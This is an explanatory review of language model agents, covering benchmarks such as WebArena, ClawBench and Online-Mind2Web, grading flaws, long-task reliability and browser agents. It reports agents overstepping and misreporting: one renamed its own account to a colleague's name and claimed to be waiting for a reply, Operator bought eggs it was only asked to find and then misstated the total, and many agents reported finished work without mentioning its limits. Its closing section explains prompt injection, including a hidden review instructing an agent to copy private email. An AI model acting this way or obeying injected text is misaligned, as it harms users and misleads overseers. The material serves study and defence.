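# Language model agents in web interaction, software engineering and scientific discovery

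## What changes when a language model acts instead of answering

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. A language model agent puts the same kind of model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, and other software carries it out. The result is returned to the model as text, and the model chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model indicates that the task is finished or when a limit on time or money is reached. Businesses began to adopt such agents in large numbers from late 2023, mainly for programming and customer service. People now also use them to operate websites and do parts of scientific research.

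### The parts of an agent

The terms are new, and authors define them differently. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses *model* only for the language model itself, which has no memory between calls and no way to act. An *agent* is a model in a loop, and the *harness* is the software that runs the loop. The harness passes the model's chosen actions to the tools that perform them and manages how much of the past the model sees at each step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses "agent" more narrowly, for the model and its prompting without the harness. The wider sense is more useful for interpreting test scores, because a score always depends on both the model and the harness. Chen and colleagues note that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

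An agent's *environment* is what it acts on and observes, such as a shop's website, a code repository or a laboratory. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves from its current state sₜ to a new state with a probability that depends on both sₜ and aₜ. The agent then receives an observation, which usually reveals only part of the state, so it has to choose its next action from the history of what it has seen and done.

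A *trajectory* is the record of every observation and action in one run, along with any reasoning the model wrote in between. The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded.

### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its best-known form. Most earlier work had either prompted models to reason in writing before they answered (chain of thought) or had them choose actions with little written reasoning. ReAct interleaves reasoning and acting by adding any text to the set of permitted actions. Such text, called a *thought*, changes only the context, which is the text the model uses to choose its next action. It does not affect the environment or return an observation.

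Yao and colleagues allowed three actions besides thoughts for answering questions from Wikipedia. A search returns the first five sentences of an article, or a list of similar titles if the article does not exist. A lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, and a finish action submits the answer. Suppose an agent with these actions must use an invented encyclopedia to find out how old the engineer of the Skerrow Point lighthouse was when its lamp was first lit.

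| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I need the engineer's name and the date of the first lighting. | Search "Skerrow Point lighthouse" | Five sentences. One names the engineer, Ines Marrow. None gives a date. |
| 2 | The date may stand further down the same page. | Look up "lamp" | "The lamp first shone in June 1887." |
| 3 | Now I need Marrow's date of birth. | Search "Ines Marrow" | No such article. Similar titles: "Ines Marrow (painter)" and "I. T. Marrow". |
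| 4 | A painter probably did not build a lighthouse. I will try the other title. | Search "I. T. Marrow" | "Ines Tamsin Marrow, civil engineer, born in January 1849..." |
| 5 | From January 1849 to June 1887 is 38 years. | Finish with "38" | None. The run ends. |

Nobody could have scripted the fourth action in advance, because it uses a title that first appears in the third observation. The run could also have gone wrong at this step without any sign of trouble. If the agent had opened the painter's article, it would have found a date of birth, subtracted correctly and submitted the wrong age.

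On real questions, ReAct removed one kind of error but introduced others. Yao and colleagues tested it with Google's PaLM-540B model. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, ReAct got 60.9% right and chain of thought got 56.3%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more articles, ReAct got 27.4% and chain of thought got 29.4%. They classified 200 HotpotQA runs by hand and found that hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But in 23% of ReAct's failures, a search had returned nothing useful, and another recurring problem was that the agent got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Written thoughts helped more when the task consisted of acting. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of games and the best prompt without thoughts completed 45%.

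*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of those gains. It attributes them to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks, and finds that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that interleaved thoughts made the models of 2022 better planners, but not to using the loop to build agents, as Wiedmann and colleagues still did for their test agents in 2026.

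### What acting adds

The ReAct experiments were designed to be harmless. Agents could not edit Wikipedia, and their purchases on WebShop, a mock online shop, involved no real money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a run in a less restricted environment, a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Turner. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

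The agent was working from a partial view, as agents normally do. It could not see directly whether Turner had the message, and it did not act on either of the two observations that contained evidence that he did not. In *τ-bench*, a customer service test (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent learns what the shop's database contains only by querying it, and what the customer wants only by asking.

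The renaming also changed what the agent would encounter later, because the chat now contained an Alex Turner who was the agent itself. When a model answers a list of independent questions, its answers don't affect the questions that follow, but an agent that renames an account or deletes a file changes the conditions for its later steps. The consequences also fall on people who never gave the agent a task. In a real company, a colleague would have received a message meant for someone else, and Turner would have shared a name with another account in the chat.

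How much such mistakes matter depends largely on whether anyone can undo them. An action is reversible if a further action can restore the environment to its earlier state without too much effort or expense, and before anyone has relied on the change. Editing a file under version control is reversible. Renaming the account was also reversible, though the agent never reversed it. Sending a message is not reversible once someone has read it. A payment is only partly reversible, because a refund compensates for the first transaction without erasing it.

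Computer systems usually recover from failure by saving a program's state at intervals and returning to the last good copy. This often falls short for agents. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's state does not undo its effects on the outside world, and that the restored agent may issue the same payment again. Ordinary software attaches a key to each request so that the recipient can discard duplicates, but an agent's model writes the request again, perhaps differently, so the old key may not match. Of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored system would have followed again. Anthropic's Claude classified the runs, using one instance per run, and rated its own confidence as medium more often than high.

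### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent has more chances to go wrong on a long task. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that the agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show in a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer and raises the chance of completing the hundred-step task from 37% to 90%.

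Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time by assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. In this model, an agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

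The model is too simple, first because agents can repair errors. The lighthouse agent's third action failed, but recovering took only one extra step. If an agent with a 1% error rate fixes nine in ten errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing the hundred-step task rises to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found that later models were markedly better than an older GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. But in 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trajectory contained evidence that could have exposed the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Their sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

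The independence assumption fails too. An agent might meet two kinds of task equally often and succeed at 99.9% of steps on one kind and 95% on the other. Over a hundred steps, it would complete about 90% of the first kind and under 1% of the second, or roughly 46% overall. Averaging the step rates first, to 97.45%, would give a prediction of 8%.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this sort in practice. It tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, which the agents completed by sending requests to simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when each stood alone. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask in a chain and the earlier ones on which the result depends. The other likely cause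 is that a model that handles the early part of a given chain tends to handle the rest.

Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes it harder to tell how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate and now holds that an agent's risk of failure declines as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish this. In the example with two kinds of task, most runs that have not failed after fifty steps are on easy tasks, so the overall failure rate falls even though the rate within each task is constant.

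There is evidence that the risk of an error at each step can rise over a long task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and told them, turn by turn, which numbers to add to a running total, so the models needed neither planning nor outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Past errors did not affect models that reason at length before each answer in this way, but these models can still do worse on longer tasks. Zhao gave two open reasoning models a short and a long version of the same task, and in all four experiments they did worse in the long version on the steps common to both. Longer lists in the prompt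 appeared to be the largest cause.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports positively correlated errors, and concludes that they make long tasks exponentially harder than the independent model predicts. Correlation alone does not have this effect, because at the same average success rate per step, errors that cluster in some runs leave more runs without errors. Long tasks become harder than pⁿ implies because the success rate per step falls, as in Zhao's experiments.

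### Repeated runs

Models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues later introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* to measure the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times and succeeds seven times. Of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, only one contains no successes, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, about 99%. In 35 of them all three attempts succeeded, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, about 29%. In general, with c successes in n attempts, the estimates are 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) and C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. Agents with the same success rate can differ on this average. An agent that always solves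 seven tasks in ten and never solves the others has a pass^3 of 70%, while one with a 70% chance on every task has a pass^3 of about 34%.

The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Pass@k is appropriate if failures do no harm and a reliable check can pick out the success. If every attempt sends a payment or answers a customer, pass^k is the appropriate measure. The choice can greatly change how far apart models appear. The 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested were within seven percentage points of each other on pass@5, but 44 points apart on pass^5.

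### Grading the end or the way there

A grader can check the environment's final state or the trajectory that led to it. *τ-bench* mainly checks the final state. Its grader compares the shop's database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's replies contained the required information. This method is fast and objective, and it leaves the agent free to take any route. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation: an agent that books a return without the customer's confirmation breaks the shop's rules but can still pass. Similarly, if the colleague in the software company had replied with the location, and the agent had copied the repository and started the server, a grader that checked only those last two steps would have recorded a success despite the false name.

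Wang and colleagues distinguish task completion, where the final state meets the goal, from policy-compliant completion, where the agent also had authority to take every action along the way. Checking for policy compliance requires examining the agent's trajectory, which is slower and less certain than checking the final state. Legitimate ways to reach the same goal vary too much for a simple comparison with a reference solution, so a person or another model often has to judge.

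An agent can also reach the correct final state but report it wrongly. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan and colleagues analyzed failing runs on 20-subtask chains after excluding the chain families with tasks that no model passed. In 77% of these runs, the agent left the simulated service in the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Almost all of these cases came from two of the simulated services, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in general.

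### Who can tell the agent that it was wrong

An agent can fix only the errors it knows about. METR's researchers noticed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback. Websites, software projects and scientific research differ widely in who or what can provide that feedback, how soon it arrives, and how much effort or money it takes to get.

When an agent makes a formal mistake on a website, such as entering an impossible date, the page immediately shows an error message. But if the agent orders the wrong size, the page confirms the order. Only the customer can tell that something went wrong, possibly days later when the parcel arrives, and must then return the goods or lose the money spent on them.

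Software projects offer more feedback, because a compiler or a test suite can expose a fault within seconds or minutes. The agent can run either one as often as needed, using some computing each time. Faults that no test covers remain until they are found by a human reviewer, who may take days, or by users of the released program.

Scientific tasks vary the most in how easily an agent's work can be checked. A proof checker can reject a faulty formal proof without an expert reading it. A laboratory experiment may take weeks and use up materials, and a negative result may not show whether the idea or the procedure was at fault. The only real test of a conclusion in a written report may be for another researcher to repeat the work, which may take years or never happen.

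## WebArena and tests on live websites

Designers lay out web pages for people, so at every step a web agent's harness must convert the current page into input for the model and the model's reply into a click or typing. An error in either conversion can make the agent fail a task that the model otherwise understood.

### Seeing a page and acting on it

A harness can present a web page to the model in three ways. It can send the page's code (HTML), which is complete but long because much of it only governs layout. It can send the *accessibility tree*, a shorter outline that browsers build for screen readers and similar aids. The outline lists each useful element's role (link, button, text box), text and a few properties. If the model accepts images, the harness can also send a screenshot.

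The agent can click, type, scroll, press a key combination, switch tabs, go to an address or go back, as a person at a computer would. The hard part is matching an intention to the right element, which researchers call *grounding*. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) numbered every element, so the agent chooses from a list. If the outline of a shop page lists element 1582 as a button with the text "Add to Cart", the agent clicks it by issuing the action "click 1582". It can still choose the wrong one of twenty "Add to Cart" buttons, but its click cannot land between two of them. An agent that has only a screenshot must supply coordinates, and a small error may make it click a neighbouring button or nothing at all.

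Numbering does not work everywhere. Microsoft's Office for the web draws much of its interface as an image, so the page's code does not contain a spreadsheet's cells. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, in which agents worked from screenshots alone. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Terra, Opus and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. The testers examined the errors of seven models, and misread screens caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. In this kind of software at least, the best agents of late 2026 can evidently click and type accurately, and their remaining errors come mostly from misreading the screen. Agents seldom report their errors. Across all models, 400 finished attempts lost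 points, and in 349 of these the agent reported that the work was done without mentioning any limitation.

### WebArena's copied websites

Zhou and colleagues wanted a realistic test that others could repeat exactly. Live sites change without notice and use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that keep programs out, so the researchers built working copies from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. They made an online shop with about 90,000 products, a forum like Reddit with 127,390 posts, a copy of GitLab (a site where programmers store and discuss code) with 300 repositories, and the management pages of an online store. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline Wikipedia and some user manuals.

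Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds both its software and its data. After an agent has deleted a review or placed an order, the tester discards the altered copy and starts a new one from the image in at most a minute. The agent starts out logged in as a user with an existing account history. Its shopping account has more than 35 orders over two years, so testers can ask when the user last bought shampoo, and the agent must go through the orders to find the answer.

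The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in. Some require the agent to find information, some to reach a particular page, and some to make a change, such as adding a post or changing settings. A few are impossible. For example, the shop lists no telephone number, so the correct response to a request for it is "N/A".

One of the tasks is to post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The instruction does not name a section of the forum, so the agent has to work out that the question belongs in the one for New York. It might open the list of sections, click "nyc", click the button for a new post, type a title and the question, submit the form, and stop once the new post appears. The grader, a short program, does not check these steps. It finds the address of the latest post and fetches the post's text. The run scores one if the address contains "/f/nyc"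 and the text contains "a car in NYC", and zero otherwise.

The check only approximates the request. It would have failed an agent that posted "Is a car necessary in New York?", even though that is what the user wanted, and passed one that posted "I am selling a car in NYC" in the same section.

For tasks that ask for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, the answer must match the stored one exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning according to GPT-4, as with "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes". Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's judgments by hand and agreed with 39.

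The best agent in 2023, GPT-4 with written reasoning before each action, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, each from a different template. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or not finishing the task. In one failed run, GPT-4 was asked to name the best-selling product of 2022 and read a list of recent best sellers off the store's front page instead of generating the report for the year. In another, it typed "DMV area" into a search box repeatedly until it reached the step limit, although the page's outline showed that the box already contained those words.

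When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. Without that instruction, it scored 14.41%.

### Scores in 2026 and what the grader missed

The highest score on Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard in March 2026 was 71.6%, close to the students' result, for an agent called OpAgent. By December, Artificial Analysis considered the other public browser tests nearly saturated for frontier models, meaning that the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

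WebArena percentages do not all measure the same thing, though. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on another agent, describes a run that used extra prompts for each task category and a grading scheme that included a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a subset of 165 tasks, and the original grader accepted only 26% to 31% of the runs. They limited the agent to 15 or 25 actions, but the higher limit did not clearly help, so other parts of the harness more likely explain the gap from 71.6%.

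Gan and colleagues then reviewed every failed GPT-5.5 run by hand. Across four settings, they found 47 successes that the grader had rejected. Counting these raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best setting, the number of completed tasks rose from 51 to 63. The grader typically rejected these runs because a correct answer was in the wrong format, the final check missed a change to the site, or the agent reached a valid result but then took an unsuitable closing action. The 102 runs that had actually failed often contained scrolling loops, unfinished searches, premature answers and half-completed forms.

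Because this audit covered only failures, its corrected scores still include any runs that the grader passed by mistake. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs with human verdicts. Human graders found that a Claude 3.7 agent completed 55.1% of its WebArena tasks, compared with 30.8% under the official rules. But across the agents in the collection, only 79% of the WebArena runs that passed under those rules were real successes. The grader is too strict more often than it is too lenient, but correcting only its wrongful failures may make the scores too high.

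*WebArena Verified* is a more thorough repair, based on an audit of all 812 tasks. It clarifies ambiguous instructions and fixes checks that did not fit their tasks. The new grader compares values by type instead of searching the answer for a string, and for tasks that change something, it checks the site's stored data. Agents also have to return a status code. According to ServiceNow's project page, these codes distinguish "not found" from "permission denied", for example. The original test used a catch-all "N/A", which an agent could also produce by giving up. For one baseline agent, the repairs cut the number of wrongly failed runs by about 11%. Tests of coding agents have needed similar repairs.

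### Why scores on live sites were too high

The best-known test on live sites was WebVoyager, with 643 tasks on 15 sites. By early 2025 developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on it. Xue and colleagues doubted these figures and wrote a very simple agent to test them. The agent searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

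The grading was also too generous. WebVoyager's grader is a language model that reads the screenshots and the agent's closing message, and it often accepted claims the agent had invented in that message. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) found ambiguous tasks in the same test and differences in how people ran it, which made scores hard to compare.

Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. They began with 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on recorded pages, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept or rewrote some of the working tasks, added new ones, and left out vague tasks and sites with strong bot protection. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of the new tasks.

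Each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google. At least two people graded every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. Since this takes a lot of human time, the researchers also developed WebJudge, an automatic grader. In WebJudge, a language model first lists the task's requirements, such as the location and minimum rating in a search for a restaurant. It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, it decides whether the run succeeded from the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge does not read the agent's closing message, so invented claims there cannot affect the grade, but an agent could find the right page, tell the user the wrong price and still pass.

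| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Four of the six agents scored about 30%, and the best of these four was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Average success was 31.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took a person six to ten steps than on tasks that took up to five, and it fell another 15.4 points on longer tasks. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting. It often overlooked a price limit or a date range, or entered the wrong one.

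The table also shows how much the scores depend on the judge. The same Operator runs scored 71.8% with one model as the judge and 58.3% with o4-mini. The o4-mini score is only three points below the human one, but o4-mini and the human graders disagreed about roughly one Operator run in six. Their disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so they have little effect on an average over 300 tasks. They do make WebJudge a weak guide to whether a particular run succeeded.

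Later results in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) show how much the harness can affect cost. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in the Browser-Use harness for $1,577, and 36.7% in SeeAct for $246. GPT-5 in SeeAct had the highest score, 42.3%, at a cost of $171.

### Tasks that end in an order

Most tests on live sites ask agents to find things, because a test that asked them to buy things would produce real orders. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by blocking the final step of each task. Its 153 tasks on 144 live sites include purchases, appointments and job applications. A person first completes each task and identifies the single network request that would make it final, such as the one sent by a shop's "Place order" button. When an agent triggers that request, software in the browser records its contents and blocks it. Earlier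 requests go through to the real site. In the 153 human runs, the software caught every final request and did not block any ordinary browsing. The benchmark leaves out tasks with irreversible steps before the final request, which this method cannot make safe, and tasks that require a code from the user's phone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the agent by comparing its run and the blocked request with the human versions. The grader agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. The reviewer gave both models slightly higher totals than the grader did, so grader bias towards Sonnet 4.6 does not explain the large gap between the two models' scores.

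Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 followed with 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that none of the eight models completed. The models all date from April 2026 or earlier, so the results do not cover GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

Many runs ended just before the click that would have completed the task. *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes two examples. On the Korean cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Sonnet 4.6 found the product, put it in the basket and went to the checkout, but the run ended after 121 browser actions, halfway through entering the street address. GPT-5.4 had to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets on the delivery site DoorDash. It said both items were correct and stopped without placing the order.

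Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as hesitation. For six of the eight models, many failures occurred at the final confirmation page. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants. An agent that stops to ask for approval before it pays will fail ClawBench, but it may spare its user an unwanted purchase. Other runs failed because the site detected and blocked the agent, so the score partly reflects the sites' defences. Failed runs were often long. Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 120 browser actions in failed runs and 64 in successful ones, and many of the extra actions were repeated attempts to get past such a block.

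Rankings by companies that sell web services are weaker evidence. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026), a TechRadar article, draws on research by Decodo, which sells proxy and web-scraping services. Decodo rated 45 agents on ten functions, such as filling in forms and completing purchases, by comparing the makers' documentation with practical tests (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*). Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act led with 18 points out of 20. The points measure the range of an agent's abilities, so a score of 18 does not mean that it completes 90% of its tasks.

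### Copies or live sites

To measure an agent's reliability, testers need to run the same task many times, which they can do on a copied site by resetting it after each run. On live sites, layouts change, different visitors may see different versions of a page, and an agent may be blocked one day and not the next. ClawBench's runs are also expensive, which limited how often Zhang and colleagues could repeat them. To partly make up for this, they keep a video, screenshots, network traffic and other records of every run, so that others can check a verdict even if nobody can reproduce the run.

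Copies of websites usually have fewer problems than live sites. When Kara and colleagues, in *WAREX*, simulated common website failures in WebArena and two other tests, success rates dropped significantly. Developers are also more likely to tune their agents to a test when it uses a handful of sites that stay the same for years, as the special prompts in *Surfer 2* illustrate. *WebArena-Pro* addresses this with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, some of which involve audio or video. Its best agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0%. The same model scored 9.8% on ClawBench, which uses live sites. The tasks and harnesses differ too much to attribute this gap to live sites alone, but the 37.0% shows that a test on copies can be hard even without CAPTCHAs.

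Copies of websites also degrade over time, though more slowly than live sites. *Web$hell* (2026) uses only 789 of the 812 *WebArena Verified* tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 was no longer available for download. Its second test uses live pages and leaves out questions whose pages have become inaccessible or no longer contain the evidence for the answer.

The office test by Artificial Analysis avoids part of this dilemma. Its agents use Microsoft's live software, but they work on files in a OneDrive folder that the testers control. The testers can supply fresh files for every attempt, and a program can check the saved results cell by cell. This works because the task changes only those files. A restaurant order or a job application changes records that belong to someone else, and a tester cannot restore them.

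## Browser agents that act for a user

In February 2025 Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in its own web browser, bought a dozen eggs without being told to. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, was testing it. As he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he had asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and given it his address. He had also logged it in to grocery delivery services so that it could search them, which gave it access to the credit cards saved in those accounts.

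Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it he was fine with adding more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had chosen eggs for $13.19 and paid $18.24 in delivery, service and bag fees, a priority charge and a tip, for a total of $31.43. It reported the purchase only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68.

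Operator made an ordinary error of the kind that web benchmarks measure when it missed the cheaper eggs, but buying eggs at all was a different kind of failure, because Fowler had authorised only a search. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but it did not do so here. The company told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun to add stricter requirements.

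The safeguard was weak because it relied on the model to recognise when it should ask for confirmation. In a pre-launch test described in its *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the product, OpenAI found that the model asked an average of 92% of the time across 607 tasks with risky actions. An agent that skips about one confirmation in twelve will eventually buy something by mistake if enough people use it.

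### From Operator to agentic browsers

Operator worked from screenshots and could do anything in its browser that a mouse and keyboard allow, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. Google had shown a similar research prototype in December 2024 called Project Mariner, a Chrome extension that could shop, look things up and fill in forms. In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with its research agent in a product called ChatGPT agent.

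An *agentic browser* has the agent built in. Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, released one called Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Atlas in October. Fowler had to log Operator in to each service by hand, and he found the constant pauses one of its biggest limitations. An agent in the user's own browser can work in accounts where the user is already logged in, which makes it more useful but also means that a mistake or attack can do more harm.

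Companies have already discontinued several of these early products, including Google's Project Mariner in May 2026 and OpenAI's Atlas in August, less than a year after its launch. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI sets Aug. 9 end date for ChatGPT Atlas* reports that Atlas's browsing features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app, which includes ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. In late October OpenAI gave that agent a new model for computer use, GPT-6.1 Terra, according to its release notes, *Versioonimärkmed* (2026).

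In January, Google launched auto browse, an agent built into Chrome (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Since July, Google's assistant Gemini Spark has also been able to use auto browse, with the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords (Coimbra and Dsilva, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, 2026). Competitors include Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and in September Meta introduced Muse, an assistant that can shop for its users.

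### Why a web page can give an agent orders

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone places text in material that an agent will read, so that the agent mistakes it for instructions. The attacker can do this with a product review or an email, without breaking into the user's computer or the website.

The attack works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the page in the same context, and predicts its next action from all of it. Older software can keep commands and data apart. When a well-written program looks up a customer's name in a database, it sends the name separately from the command, so the database will not execute the name even if it contains a command. A language model has no such barrier. The harness can mark the text of a page and tell the model to treat it as data, but respecting those markers is learned behavior,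 and the model does not always do it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to choose a tent from an online shop, using a browser that is logged in to the user's email account. An attacker has posted a review of one tent containing instructions for agents, written in white text on a white background. The agent reads the review to help it choose. If it mistakes the instructions for part of its task, it may open the mailbox, copy a private message and paste it into a form that the attacker can read.

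A browser normally prevents one site from reading another. Code on a shop's page cannot read the user's mailbox, even if both are open in neighbouring tabs. The agent gets around this separation because it can read both tabs, just as the user can. The email service has little basis for rejecting the agent's requests, since they come from the user's browser with the user's login. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that an injected instruction could make the agent publish private information or forward emails to an outside service.

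To the user, a purchase caused by prompt injection looks much like a mistaken one, such as the egg order in Fowler's case, which involved no attacker. Some of the same safeguards apply to both.

### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios before its release. According to the system card, 62% of the attacks succeeded when the model had no defences, 47% when its prompt warned it to be careful, and 23% when the final, fully trained model was used. OpenAI therefore added a separate monitor that checks the screen and pauses the agent if it detects an attack.

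Anthropic published a similar comparison in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). Its testers ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, and the attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new defences and 11.2% with them. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions hidden in invisible form fields or a tab's title, the defences cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. That November, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, on a harder test in which the attacker was a program that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic still described 1% as a meaningful risk.

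These rates cannot show which company's agent was safer, because each company chose its own attacks. They also depend on the attackers' skill. A defence that stops every attack in a fixed set may fail against someone who studies it and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed new attacks for each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the new attacks. These were research defences rather than complete browser products, but the result is a good reason to give more weight to tests with adaptive attackers, such as Anthropic's second one.

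An agent can also start following an injected instruction but fail to complete it. *WASP* (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025) used copies of websites from the WebArena family and limited the attacker to what an ordinary user of those sites could do, such as posting a comment. Depending on the model and the setup, agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of runs, but completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Many of the attacks failed because the agents were not good enough at using websites. That protection disappears as agents improve, so how often agents start to obey is probably the better indicator of risk for agents in late 2026.

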